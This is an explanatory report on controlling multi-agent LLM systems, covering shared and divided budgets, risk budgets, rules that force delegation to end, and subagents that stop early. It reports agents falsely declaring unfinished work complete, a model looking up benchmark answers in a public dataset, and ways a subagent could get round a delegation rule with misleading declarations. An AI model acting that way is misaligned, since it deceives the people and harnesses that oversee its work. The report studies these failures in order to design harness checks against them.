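Checking the budget before each call isn't enough to prevent overruns if subagents run in parallel. In Khan's main experiment on delegation, three subagents share a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. The harness estimates that a call will cost 31 units, but it costs 23. All three subagents check the balance at about the same time, see 60 units and start their calls. They record their spending only afterwards, when the total has reached 69 units.

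Programmers call this a race condition. The overspending here is 15%, but it grows with the number of subagents. If 100 subagents passed the same check, they would spend 2,300 units, or 38 times the budget.

A lock prevents the race by letting only one subagent at a time check the balance and reserve money. The first one reserves 31 units, which leaves 29, so the harness refuses the other two.

Khan compared careless and careful versions in two programming languages, Python and Rust, running each version 30 times:

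| Version | Budget | Runs that overspent | Subagents that ran | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Python, with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 |

The last version spent less because it used a shorter prompt. Khan set the model to give nearly the same output every time, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated 30 times. They show how the race works but not how often it happens in practice.

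The split budget of 60 prevented an overrun only because none of the subagents ran. Each received 20 units, less than the estimated 31, so the harness refused all three calls, although 60 units would have been enough for two. With 100 units, all three could run. But the careless Python version would also have stayed within a budget of 100, so that test shows only that the Rust version doesn't block everything.

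### What the type system adds

Rust's compiler tracks which part of the code owns each value. In Khan's system, spending from a budget or splitting it uses up the old budget and returns a new one. Code that copies a budget, spends it twice or keeps using it after giving it away doesn't compile. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the careless program, and the compiler rejected all of them. In Python, the programmer has to remember to use the lock everywhere.

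The spending limit is enforced by ordinary subtraction while the program runs, not by the compiler. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked equally well. Code can evade the limit by creating a new budget, so Khan restricts which files may create one. Most of the incidents in the catalogue come from Python projects, which can't use the Rust protection without rewriting code.

The type system also can't correct a bad estimate. Khan's system assumes that a call can't produce more tokens than the output limit the harness sets. But providers also bill for the hidden tokens that reasoning models use to think, which can be 5 to 50 times as many as the visible ones and may not count towards that limit. This is a serious gap, because most of the strongest current models reason this way. To deal with it, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own limits on thinking and using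 the shared budget as a backup.

A provider might also report too few tokens. In Khan's simulation of a provider that reported half the real usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions overspent. When it reported a fifth, every session overspent, by 138% on average. Checking the actual bill after every three calls reduced the average overspend to 23%.

High estimates are safer but make the budget harder to use fully. Khan's default method reserved about six times the actual cost on average, so near the end of a budget the harness can refuse calls that would have fit within it. Asking the provider to count the tokens first gives a much closer estimate but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

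### Codex's shared token budget

In June 2026, OpenAI added a token budget to Codex that covers every agent in a run, or "rollout". After each response, the harness subtracts the tokens used from a shared balance (rka-oai, 2026, *[codex] rollout budget implementation (2/N)*). Output tokens and input tokens that the provider hasn't recently processed have adjustable weights.

The harness also adds reminders of the remaining balance to each agent's context. An agent receives one with its first request and, by default, another each time the run uses a further 10% of the budget. The harness repeats the reminder after summarising an agent's context, in case the summary omits the balance. These reminders can help an agent plan, but Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded tight budgets stated in their prompts.

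When the budget runs out, the harness aborts the turn of the agent that used the last of it. As rka-oai (2026) explains in *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*, other agents can finish the responses they are writing, and then the harness aborts their turns too.

A run can therefore exceed its budget by about one response per active agent. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, a guide for Codex users, gives the example of ten agents writing 2,000 tokens each, which adds 20,000 tokens. Input counts too, so if each agent also read 8,000 new tokens, and input and output both had a weight of 1, the excess would be 100,000 tokens. A concurrency cap limits the excess by limiting how many responses can be in progress when the budget runs out.

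An automated code reviewer warned that resuming an old run would give it a full budget again. It is unclear whether OpenAI fixed this.

The Chinese edition of OpenAI's sample configuration (*示例配置*) lists the feature as under development and off by default. Users who haven't turned it on have no such limit, even with many subagents running. The guide for Codex users cites a bug report in which 248 sessions over two days used up a weekly allowance 20 to 50 times faster than a single agent would. As of September, users couldn't check the remaining balance because the reminders went only to the models.

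### Dividing a budget among subagents

When all agents share one budget, a single wasteful subagent can leave nothing for the others. Ye and Tan's system, Agent Contracts, gives each agent its own budget. A contract specifies what the agent must produce, which tools it may use, how many tokens and how much time it has, and what ends the work. A boss agent writes a contract for each subagent, and the subagents' budgets can't add up to more than the boss's. The same rule applies if the subagents delegate further.

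Suppose a boss agent has 100,000 tokens. It keeps 15% for coordination and unexpected costs and divides the other 85,000 equally among five subagents, so each gets 17,000. If every agent delegates the same way, agents in the second layer get 2,890 tokens each and those in the third get about 490, which is too little for most tasks. The division therefore discourages deep trees even without a nesting limit. Unused tokens return to a shared pool for other agents to use.

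Ye and Tan tested the system on 50 research topics, with one agent to gather information, one to analyse it and one to write the report. They report no violations of the rule for dividing budgets, meaning that the agents' allowances never added up to more than the total. One agent still exceeded its own allowance, using 56,000 tokens instead of 40,000 before the harness stopped it, because the harness could count tokens only after each call. In Khan's comparison, Agent Contracts refused calls in advance and never exceeded the budget, and neither did the Rust version or a Python counter with a lock.

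In another test, one agent wrote code and a second reviewed it. Contracts cut average token use from 34,606 to 3,461 per problem, but the agents solved 37 of the 70 problems instead of 42. The drop in problems solved could be due to chance, though a hard stop can also cut off useful work. The token limit was 50,000, far above either average, so it probably stopped few runs. The contracts also cut the maximum number of rounds from six to three and showed agents how much of their budget they had used, which may explain most of the reduction in token use.

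### Budgeting the risk of harm

A shared budget can also limit the probability of irreversible harm, such as a data leak or a faulty change to a live service. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Molly Wang, 2026) proposes such a system. (This is not the Wang cited for the recursion tests.) Every agent with authority to take actions that could cause such harm adds to the risk, but agents that only explore possibilities in a sandbox do not, because outside controls prevent the harm.

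Agents can therefore start sandboxed subagents without using any of the risk budget. When an agent asks to do something irreversible, the harness estimates an upper bound on the probability that the action will cause harm. It deducts that amount before granting permission, or refuses if the balance is too low. If each action deducts 1%, a 5% budget allows five such actions in a run.

If the estimates are valid, the probability of any harm in the run is at most 5%, even if one fault could make several actions fail together. This is because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities.

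The difficulty is getting valid estimates, which have to account for how the agents chose each action. Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmless and the other half have a 2% chance of causing harm. The average chance is 1%, but if the boss agent sends only the risky actions for approval, the correct charge for each is 2%.

Wang also uses the branching process to study how risk grows when agents pass authority to their subagents without a budget. What matters is the average number of authorised subagents per authorised agent. An agent can start three sandboxed subagents and stay below the threshold of 1, provided that fewer than a third of them receive authority on average. If each authorised agent has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, the probability of harm somewhere in the tree is:

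| Authorised subagents per authorised agent | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 1.0 | 9.7% |
| 1.4 | 51.9% |

Making each agent safer hardly helps when agents start more than one authorised subagent each on average. At an average of 1.4, cutting the risk of harm per agent from 0.5% to 0.001% lowers the total risk only to 51.1%. This is because the tree of authorised agents has a 51.1% chance of growing forever, and in an endless tree even a tiny risk per agent eventually leads to harm.

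Wang then simulated 200,000 cases in which a boss agent chose the best of several candidates and authorised only that one. If every candidate used up 1% of a 5% risk budget, the boss agent could consider at most five. If only the chosen candidate used up any of the budget, considering 14 worked best, and the average result was 5.75% better. The simulation used no language models. The advantage depends on the sandbox being secure and on candidates taking few resources to produce.

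A risk budget doesn't guarantee that a run ends. Sandboxed agents use none of it, so they can keep multiplying. Even authorised actions could continue forever if, for example, their charges kept halving, from 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, because the total would never exceed 5%. The B/c argument works for money because every call has a minimum cost. Wang therefore recommends separate limits on computing and on the number of agents running at once.

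## Lossless Context Management: a rule that each delegation must shrink the task

A budget ends a run when the money is gone, even if the work is unfinished. A run could also end because each subagent gets a smaller job than the agent above it, until the jobs are too small to pass on. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe a coding agent with such a rule and claim that it needs no depth limit.

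Lossless Context Management (LCM) is mainly the memory system of an agent named Volt. The harness saves every message in a database. When the context fills up, the harness replaces old messages with summaries that include labels an agent can use to find the originals.

The rule is meant to prevent a failure in which each subagent passes its whole task to a new one and none of them does any work. Anthropic tried to make this failure less common in Claude Code in July. Volt's harness is supposed to make it impossible.

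### What a subagent has to declare

Volt's agents start a single subagent with a tool named Task. A subagent that uses Task must fill in two extra fields, describing the work it is handing off and the work it will keep. For example, a subagent reviewing 100 files might hand off the 40 that deal with payments and keep the other 60. If a subagent would hand off all its work, the harness rejects the call and returns an instruction to do the work directly.

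The root agent is exempt from the rule, since it has no parent that could have passed it the same task. Read-only agents that explore files are exempt because they can't start subagents. The rule also doesn't cover a second tool, Tasks, which starts two or more subagents in parallel.

Ehrlich and Blackman don't explain how the harness decides whether a subagent is handing off everything, and neither does the introduction to Volt that its developer, Voltropy, published on GitHub. The harness might check only that the second field isn't empty, and then any text would pass. It might instead ask a language model to judge the two descriptions, but then the guarantee would depend on that model's judgement. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which is about checking language models' reasoning, recommends that a model make the declaration and ordinary code judge it.

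### The evidence from OOLONG

Ehrlich and Blackman report "no instances of excessive or runaway delegation" in their tests. They compared Volt with Claude Code on OOLONG, a long-list benchmark, using documents of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for simple jobs.

Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3. Claude Code was slightly ahead at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, but Volt led at every greater length. Volt's largest lead was 12.6 points, at 512,000 tokens.

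These averages leave out tasks where a model recognised the data. In one of them, Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, wrote that it had matched all 3,182 questions to a public dataset and so had the exact answer. Including these tasks cuts Volt's lead from 4.5 points to 2.3. Ehrlich and Blackman don't give the number of runs, so it's hard to tell how much of the lead could be chance.

The tests provide little evidence about the rule. Ehrlich and Blackman credit Volt's advantage to LLM-Map, a tool that sends each item on a list to a model in a separate call. Those calls have no tools, so they can't start subagents. The paper doesn't report how often subagents tried to delegate, how many attempts the harness rejected, or what happened without the rule. Delegation may not have run away simply because subagents rarely delegated.

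### One hundred files

The claimed guarantee rests on well-founded recursion, which has to stop because each step moves down an ordering with no endless descending chain. Suppose a subagent has to check 100 files for security bugs, and each agent can only hand off fewer files than it received. The numbers along a chain of delegation might be 100, 60, 59, 12 and 1. The chain can have at most 100 agents, because the number of files drops by at least one with each handoff and can't go below 1.

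A chain of 100 agents would still be wasteful. If each agent could hand off at most half of its files, the longest chain would have seven agents, with 100, 50, 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1 files.

But Volt's rule doesn't count files or anything else, and requiring each task to be "strictly smaller" doesn't guarantee that delegation stops under every measure of size. If the harness measured tasks in estimated minutes, an hour's work could shrink to 30 minutes, then 15, then 7.5, and so on forever. A minimum task size wouldn't fully solve this, because the sizes could also go 59.5, 59.25, 59.125 and never drop below 59. Requiring every handoff to remove at least one minute would solve it, because an hour's work would then allow at most 60 handoffs.

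Researchers who prove that ordinary programs end call such a measure a ranking function. It has to fall at every step and have a lower limit. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) gives an example of a measure that a language model might propose but that can drop below zero. Such a measure doesn't prove that the program ends, so software has to check the model's proposals.

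Descriptions in English have no such limit. Suppose the subagent with 100 files hands off "find the bugs in all 100 files" and keeps "write the report". The next subagent hands off "search all 100 files for bugs" and keeps "remove duplicates from the list". The one after that hands off the same search and keeps "make sure the search was complete". Every agent keeps some work and describes it truthfully, yet all 100 files pass down the chain unread. An agent can always find another small job of checking or tidying to keep, so the chain can go on forever.

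The descriptions can also be false, because the Task tool takes the new subagent's prompt separately from the two descriptions. A subagent could declare that it is keeping 60 files but use the prompt to delegate a review of all 100.

To close both gaps, the harness could keep the list of files itself. It would give each new subagent access only to its assigned files and refuse any handoff that didn't leave at least one file with the parent. Volt already has a check like this for summaries. If a model's summary isn't shorter than the original, the harness asks for a briefer one, and if that fails too, it cuts the text to 512 tokens without using a model. (The cut shortens only text longer than 512 tokens.)

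*Bounded Agents* (2026), a security paper, proposes a similar rule for permissions. The software around the agents decides what each one may do, and a subagent never gets more authority than its parent. It can get the same authority, so this rule alone wouldn't end a chain of delegation, but the proposal also includes a depth limit that would.

A list of files covers only part of most tasks. A task like "Find out why the program is slow" has no list to divide, and two agents may need to read the same file for different reasons. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for delegating authority, leaves each field of use to define which scopes count as narrower. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats it as unsettled how to describe a task's scope precisely enough for machines while keeping it understandable to users.

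Even when the rule works, it can block reasonable delegations. A subagent whose context is nearly full may have a good reason to pass all its remaining work to a fresh agent, but the harness would block this.

### Siblings and agents that loop alone

Limiting the length of every chain still allows an enormous tree. Suppose the first agent has 100 files, and every agent starts two subagents and gives each of them all but one of its files. Every handoff is strictly smaller and no chain has more than 100 agents, but the tree has 2^100 − 1 agents, or about 10^30. The harness can prevent this by assigning each file to only one agent. If every agent must also keep at least one file for itself, 100 files allow at most 100 agents. Retries then need their own limit, because each one assigns a file again.

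Ehrlich and Blackman exempt parallel subagents from the rule, arguing that splitting work among siblings doesn't create a chain. But a chain can form if the siblings can split their own work. If subagents can use the Tasks tool, one could pass on its whole task along with a trivial one, and the rule wouldn't apply.

The shrinking rule also can't stop a single agent from looping forever. That takes a cap on the number of passes. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, defines a small programming language for agents in which every loop has such a cap. A loop that reaches its cap returns whatever it has. Liu proved that a loop with a cap of 20 ends within 20 passes, provided every model call and tool call ends. Liu checked the proofs with the program Coq.

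The run is limited to 20 passes only because each pass can continue the loop at most once. If each pass could continue it twice, as when an agent starts two subagents, the run would still end, but it could take 2^20 − 1 passes, or about a million.

Liu also examined 835 agent configurations from GitHub. In 88 of them, the checking program found no tool for finishing and no other way to stop. Another 95 had a cap but no tool for finishing, so an agent that finished its task early might have to keep running until it reached the cap. Some of the 88 may stop through code outside the configuration file, though Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of these warnings are false alarms.

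### Letting the harness do the splitting

LLM-Map gives a much stronger guarantee than the delegation rule. The model writes a prompt, a description of the form each answer must take, and a file with one item per line. The harness then makes the calls, 16 at a time by default, and checks the form of each answer. If the form is wrong, the harness sends the model a description of the error and retries up to a fixed number of times before marking the item as failed.

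The shop with 200,000 customer messages would make at most 600,000 calls if it used one call per message and allowed up to two retries. If each call has a time limit, the batch must end, because the calls can't add messages to the list. The model can decide what to ask about each message, but its answer about one message can't change what the harness does with the next. This method therefore suits labelling complaints better than following a bug from one file to another.

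Agentic-Map works the same way but starts a full subagent for each item. These subagents can use Agentic-Map themselves, for example when each item is a software project with many files. Ehrlich and Blackman say this hasn't led to infinite recursion, probably because each level works on something smaller. The model tends to divide work this way, but the harness doesn't require it. A subagent could create a list whose only item is its own task, and nothing in the described design would stop it.

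Ehrlich and Blackman compare their operators to the loops that replaced GOTO, a command that lets a program jump to any line. These loops are easier to follow than GOTO, but not all of them are guaranteed to end. LLM-Map resembles a loop over a fixed list, which ends after the last item. Delegation is more like a "while" loop, which can run forever if its condition never becomes false.

### The Y-combinator for language models

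Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, go further and take nearly all control away from the model. Their system, λ-RLM, is a recursive language model that can't write its own code. It works as follows:

1. The harness shows the model the first 500 characters or so of a document and its length. The model chooses one of six task types, such as searching, classifying or summarising.
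2. Ordinary code decides how many pieces to make at each split (k) and how large a piece the model will read (τ).
3. If the text is no longer than τ, the harness sends it to the model.
4. Otherwise, the harness splits the text into k pieces, repeats steps 3 and 4 on each, and combines the answers by a fixed method.

The name comes from lambda calculus, a mathematical language made only of functions. These functions have no names, so they can't call themselves directly. The Y-combinator is a formula that makes recursion possible anyway, but it doesn't make the recursion stop. λ-RLM stops because every split makes the text shorter and the harness can measure its length. Volt's delegation rule lacks this measurable decrease. The proof assumes that the model always finishes on a piece that fits in its context, and that the splitting and combining code always finishes too.

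The number of model calls is

N = k^d + 1, where d = ⌈log_k(n/τ)⌉.

Here n is the length of the document, d is the number of times the harness splits it, and the brackets mean rounding up. The extra call chooses the task type. In Roy and colleagues' example, a document of 131,000 tokens contains 1,000 questions, and the model must determine which of two types is more common. The harness splits the document into five pieces of about 26,000 tokens, the model counts the types in each, and code adds the counts. That takes six calls and costs an estimated $0.17. With the same settings, the shop's 10 million tokens of messages would need four rounds of splitting and 5^4 + 1 = 626 calls.

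The formula isn't exact for every task type. Searches need fewer calls because they skip pieces that look irrelevant, while summaries need extra calls to combine the pieces. Roy and colleagues also prove that, when code does the combining, reading the pieces costs at most (nk/τ) × C(τ), where C(τ) is the cost of reading one piece. In the example, this is 25 × $0.03 = $0.75, five times the estimate for reading, because the limit allows for a nearly empty last round of splitting. The limit is firm only if the harness caps the model's output, because C(τ) also depends on the output's expected length.

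Roy and colleagues compare the $0.17 cost with that of an ordinary RLM run, which cost $1.12 and gave a wrong answer. But that appears to be Qwen3-Coder's run on OOLONG-Pairs, a different task. Qwen3-Coder's run on the trivia questions was more similar, and it gave the right answer for $0.38.

### What the fixed operators give up

The broader comparison covers nine open models and four benchmarks. The table shows the average of the nine models' scores:

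| Benchmark | Model writes the code | Fixed operators | Models that did better with their own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | 26.6 | 36.8 | 1 of 9 |
| OOLONG | 40.0 | 54.4 | 2 of 9 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 18.7 | 45.7 | 0 of 9 |
| CodeQA | 37.0 | 42.6 | 4 of 9 |

The average gain is 14.3 points. Roy and colleagues' summary gives 19.4, which doesn't match the individual scores. λ-RLM was also faster in all 36 comparisons, usually at least three times as fast.

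The fixed operators helped weak models most. The three weakest did better with them on every benchmark, but the three models in the strong group did better with their own code in half of the comparisons. On CodeQA, for instance, Llama-405B scored 62.1 with its own code and 55.7 with the operators. Roy and colleagues attribute such results to strategies that the operators can't express, such as dividing a program by function or going back to an earlier file after reading a later one. Today's best models are much stronger than any of these nine, so the restriction might hurt them more than it helps.

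λ-RLM also depends heavily on the model's first choice. When Roy and colleagues fixed the task type as "classify" on OOLONG, the score of the small model Qwen3-8B fell from 48.3% to 41.2%. The model can't notice partway through that the plan is wrong and change it, and it can't run tests or search the web.

Ehrlich and Blackman suggest that a future system could use fixed operators for most work and let the model write its own recursion for exceptional tasks. The proofs would cover only the work done with fixed operators, and the exceptional tasks would still need a cap or a budget.

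## Subagents that stop too early: the MAST failure study and later evidence

Caps, budgets and shrinking tasks can all end a run before the agents have finished the work, and agents also stop early on their own. A boss agent can easily miss this because it usually sees only a short report from each subagent, which can look much the same whether the subagent did half the work or all of it.

### The MAST study

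*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of how agent teams fail. The researchers collected 1,642 traces, or full records of runs, from seven systems, including ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. Experts read 150 of the traces and drew up a list of 14 types of failure, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Experts who labelled the same traces independently agreed closely (kappa of 0.88). A language model then labelled the full collection. It was 94% accurate when tested against the experts' labels (kappa of 0.77).

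Five of the types concern stopping or checking:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Checking only partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% |

"Not knowing when to stop" means agents miss the conditions that should end their work and keep going. This and repeated steps together make up 28.1% of the failures, more than four times the share for stopping too early. But weak checking, which accounts for 17.3% of the failures, makes early stops more harmful because nobody catches them. For example, ChatDev's reviewers could accept a chess program because its code compiled, without testing whether it followed the rules of chess.

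One run can contain several failures, so these shares don't show how often an early stop makes a run fail. The systems also used models such as GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old. Most had fixed roles instead of a boss agent that starts subagents as needed.

Studies from 2026 report different results. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model. The most common failures were incorrect checking and ignoring another agent's input. Ignoring input made up only 1.9% of the failures in the original study. The design probably explains much of the difference, because it gives agents advice that they can ignore.

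*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares MAST with a longer list of 65 failure types and finds that 63% of the failures reported on GitHub belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. MAST was developed by reading what agents did during runs, while the GitHub reports also cover problems in building and maintaining the software around the agents. A subagent can stop early because of its own behavior or because of a problem in that software.

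### When an agent wrongly declares itself done

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Alibaba's model qwen3.7-max had to complete a research project on its own. It stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, with a hypothesis but no experiment, and scored zero. In its last message, the model correctly said that only the first stage was complete and ended with "Ready for your next instruction", so a boss agent could have told it to continue.

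Other agents report that everything is finished when it isn't, as Cursor's merged planner did. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) measured how reliably current models report their progress. They used τ²-bench, a test in which an agent helps a simulated customer, for instance with a slow phone connection. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. Ordinary code compared each tag with the actual state of the simulated system.

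GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but at most 11.5% of the time when the task was partly done. Most of the wrong tags were for an earlier stage. For the five models that did worst when the task was partly done, 10% to 18% of the wrong tags at that stage marked the task as complete.

GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness. Its tags were right every time when the task was partly done, but only 48.1% of the time when the task was finished. All its wrong tags for finished tasks named an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern. This mistake is safer for a boss agent because it leads to unnecessary work instead of a gap in the answer, but it could also keep a run going after the task is done.

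Whether a model claims that a task is complete also depends on who is responsible for the remaining work. Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the model needed for an unfinished step and assigned that step to another system. Across nine models, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the same work remained unfinished. Some of these claims may have referred only to the model's own part. In a hierarchy, another agent often has the next step, so a boss agent could think "completed" includes that step when the subagent's report covers only its own work.

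A report can also leave out the reason for a gap. For example, if the York subagent couldn't open the file with the house prices, it might report on hospitals and trains without saying why the prices were missing. The boss agent's message should therefore ask the subagent to report any obstacles.

Sometimes an agent should report that it shouldn't do the task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where the agent should carry out one task in each pair and hold back from the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models were 21 percentage points better at acting than at holding back.

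### When a limit cuts the agent off

An agent that stops because it reaches a turn, time or token limit may have judged its progress correctly. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sorts the failed runs of three systems by cause. A limit on the number of rounds caused 17.24% of the failures in AutoGen-Code, 5.26% in RCLAgent and none in SWE-Agent. The percentages fit samples of only 29, 19 and 39 failures, so the highest probably represents five runs.

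When a subagent reaches its limit, the boss agent can mistake its partial output for a finished job. If a subagent has to review 12 files but reaches its limit after eight, and the harness passes on its last message without marking it as incomplete, the boss agent may conclude that the other four files have no problems. Claude Code has marked such output as partial since version 2.1.246, and the main agent can then resume the subagent.

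### When an error ends the work

Claude Code treats errors from the model provider differently depending on when they occur and whether the parent is waiting for the subagent:

| What happened | What the main agent receives |
|---|---|
| A rate limit, overload or server error stopped a foreground subagent that had written some text | The text, with a note that the subagent didn't finish |
| An API error stopped a foreground subagent that had written nothing or only called tools | An error message |
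| An API error stopped a background subagent | A failure notice with the error and the subagent's last output |

If a subagent's response breaks off partway through its text, the harness, before giving up, asks the subagent to continue. It can also switch to another model if the user has set one up for such failures.

If a foreground subagent reads 30 files and then hits an error before writing anything, the main agent receives only the error message. The harness keeps the subagent's full history, so resuming the subagent can avoid rereading the files. However, the main agent can't resume Claude Code's built-in subagents for exploring and planning.

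An agent can also have the answer but fail to deliver it in the required format. *MASLab* (2025) includes tests of the AgentVerse system with Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model from 2024. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of the failures were format errors that left the system with no final answer. Newer models make different mistakes, but a strict harness can still reject a correct report. GPT-6 Astra wrapped its progress tags in an extra layer of formatting, so Wang and colleagues' strict reader rejected all of them. The high scores above come from a second reading that removed this layer.

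### When the report gets lost

In March 2026, Codex users found that a subagent could finish its task without its parent getting the result. *Codex CLI Subagent Gotchas* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the bug, which affected early test versions of release 0.118 but not the stable release 0.117. The parent received a message that the subagent had accepted the task but "never returned the requested audit payload".

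The parent might reasonably conclude that the subagent hadn't done the work and start another subagent. If the task was to review some files, this wastes tokens. But if the task was to email 500 customers, the second subagent might email them all again. Vaughan suggests having each subagent write its result to a file, which the parent can check before repeating anything. The file also survives if the session crashes.

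A report can also go to the wrong place. In Claude Code, a subagent normally waits for the subagents it has started. But with one combination of settings, used when a program runs Claude Code without a person present, it doesn't wait for subagents running in the background. If one of them finishes after its parent, its report goes to the main conversation. The parent has already written its summary without it, so the main agent has to notice that the summary needs correcting.

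*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents with separate private information. It describes a related failure, in which an agent submits its result while still waiting for another agent's answer, and matches this to stopping too early in MAST. A harness could prevent this failure by refusing a final report while any request is open, as long as a time limit closes unanswered requests.

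### Twenty subagents at 95% each

Small failure rates add up when a task needs many subagents. Suppose the boss agent needs reports from 20 subagents, and each finishes with probability 0.95. If they succeed or fail independently, the probability that all of them finish is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If the boss agent detects every failure and retries the failed task once, a report is missing only when both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. All 20 reports then arrive with probability 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%.

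If the boss agent detects only half the failures, it retries only half of them. Each subagent's chance of finishing is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.97375, and the chance that all 20 finish is about 59%. In around 40% of runs, the boss agent would use at least one unfinished report as if it were finished.

| What the boss agent does | All 20 finish |
|---|---|
| Never retries | 36% |
| Retries the half of the failures it notices | 59% |
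| Retries every failure | 95% |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, both across subagents and between an attempt and its retry. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. If the provider has an outage, many subagents fail together, and an immediate retry fails too. If a subagent fails because its instructions mention a file that doesn't exist, a retry with the same instructions will fail again. Suppose half of all failures are of this permanent kind. The chance that all 20 subagents finish then falls from 95% to 59%, even if the boss agent detects every failure. If it misses half the failures of each kind, the chance falls to 46%.

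### Checking that the work is complete

Cemri and colleagues tested a stricter rule for finishing in ChatDev. Originally, the agents worked through a fixed series of stages, and 25.0% of the programs they wrote were correct. Clearer instructions for each role raised this to 34.4%. In another version, the agents could go back and revise, and the run ended only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment, or when they reached a maximum number of rounds. This version got 40.6% right. The percentages are 8, 11 and 13 programs out of 32, so chance could explain some of the gain.

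The chief technology officer is a language model too and can be wrong. Where possible, ordinary code should decide whether the work is complete, as in the Claude Code script that runs a project's tests before letting the agent stop. Jason Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, extends this idea to questions that agents answer by looking up data. The developer lists the answers that the task requires. For each one, the agent has to give the value, the tool results behind it and the calculation. Before accepting the work, the code checks that:

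- every required answer is there
- each tool result exists and came from a successful call
- it concerns the right subject and date
- repeating the calculation gives the same value

For example, if the York subagent reported a median house price, the code would check that the figures were for York, not Leeds, and recalculate the median. If any check failed, the subagent would have to keep working.

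Jason Liu compared this method with a stopping rule taken from existing software and with a language model that read the full record of each run. Half the runs began with the work complete, and the rest with something missing.

| Who decides | Stopped too early, out of 66 | Rejected finished work, out of 66 | Completed with evidence, out of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model | 18 | 21 | 64 |
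| Evidence check in code | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The evidence check eliminated early stops but produced only five more completed tasks than the existing rule. In the other 35 runs, the agent didn't complete the task within its limits of four decisions and three extra tool calls. The check therefore helped mainly by preventing false claims of success. It used an average of 4,653 more tokens per run than the existing rule, which cost about a quarter of a cent.

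The test used invented data and an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every question had an exact answer. Code can't check whether York is the best town for two retired parents in the same way, but it could check that the report covers all three towns and uses the same type of house in each.

A separate checking agent may help with work that code can't judge, but the language model in the table missed 18 unfinished tasks and rejected 21 finished ones. A stronger model would probably do better. But in *MASIF* (2026), people rechecked 45 runs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had searched for hidden failures and found 21 more. Only five of the 21 were found by both reviewers, so human reviewers miss failures too.

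Checking at every layer can also take many model requests. Mukkapati (2025), in *The Over-Complication Anomaly*, built a recursive hierarchy in which two checking agents, one for the details and one for the whole, had to approve each agent's work before it went up to the parent. Compared with earlier results, scores rose by 4.7% and 7.28% on two tests of reasoning but fell by 12.19% on MMLU, a test that relies more on recalling facts. The system made about 2.5 million model requests for 14,725 questions, or 170 per question, which makes little sense when the model already knows the answer. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the checkers from that of the hierarchy, and the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is old.

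Requiring agents to announce their progress can cause early stops. Wang and colleagues compared a harness that relied on progress tags with one that ended the run when the agent stopped calling tools. The task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with the tags. Of the runs with that harness, 22.7% ended because a tag was missing, and only 1.6% ended because of a false claim of completion. The agents in the two groups had different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, it seems better for a harness to prompt the agent again when a signal is missing than to end the run.

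### Returning partial work with a reason

A boss agent can respond much better if it knows why a subagent stopped:

| Reason | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The subagent reached its limit | Resume it if the partial work shows progress |
| The provider had a temporary error | Wait, then resume or retry |
| The subagent claimed to be done but a check failed | Send it back with the result of the check |
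| No report arrived | Look for saved output before repeating the work |
| Something the task needs is missing | Change the task, or tell the user |

The harness should report why the subagent stopped where it can, because it can determine with certainty whether a limit or an error ended the run. The subagent can add which parts are complete and which are missing. If the boss agent can't fill in the missing parts, it should include this information in its own report, or the gap won't be visible one layer higher.

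Resuming a subagent is usually better than starting again because the subagent doesn't have to repeat finished work. But until Anthropic fixed a bug in Claude Code, a subagent that received a message immediately after finishing could lose the record of its most recent work. A fresh start may be better when a subagent is on the wrong track, because its saved history can keep it there.

### What a tighter limit costs

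Lowering the limit reduces how much a runaway agent wastes but cuts off more agents that would have finished. In the coding test, for example, agents under Ye and Tan's contracts used far fewer tokens but solved slightly fewer problems, though the lower limit on rounds was only one of several changes.

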